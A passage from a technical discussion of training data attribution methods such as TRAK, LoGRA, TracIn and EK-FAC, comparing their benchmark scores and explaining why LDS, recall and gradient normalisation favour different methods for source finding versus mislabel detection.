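| TRAK | 0.127 | 7.77 |
| LoGRA (influence functions on projected gradients) | 0.114 | 6.34 |
| TracIn | 0.063 | 4.66 |
| Random texts | | 0.39 |

EK-FAC was the best at predicting retrained models but third at choosing texts for one more training step. TracIn's last place in the second column is surprising because, to first order, the 128 texts with the largest dot products are the best possible minibatch for a small step of plain SGD. The extra step probably used another optimizer or was large enough for curvature to matter.

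The tests also depend on different parts of the list of scores. Suppose ten of 10,000 training examples state a fact and have a true influence of 10 each, while the rest have an influence of +1 or −1, in equal numbers. A method that scores the ten sources correctly and gives everything else zero has perfect recall. Its LDS would be only about 0.3, even without retraining noise, because the small effects account for 91% of the variation between random halves of the data. A method that gets all the small effects right but gives the ten sources zero would have an LDS of about 0.95 and a recall of zero.

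Whether gradient length helps depends on the test. When self-influence at one checkpoint is used to find wrong labels, gradient length is the only signal. In a search for sources, length makes the results worse, because examples with long gradients rank high for many unrelated questions. Dividing by the lengths, which turns the dot product into a cosine, doubled the share of sources found in *DATE-LM*. The same change would make self-influence useless for finding wrong labels, because the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1.
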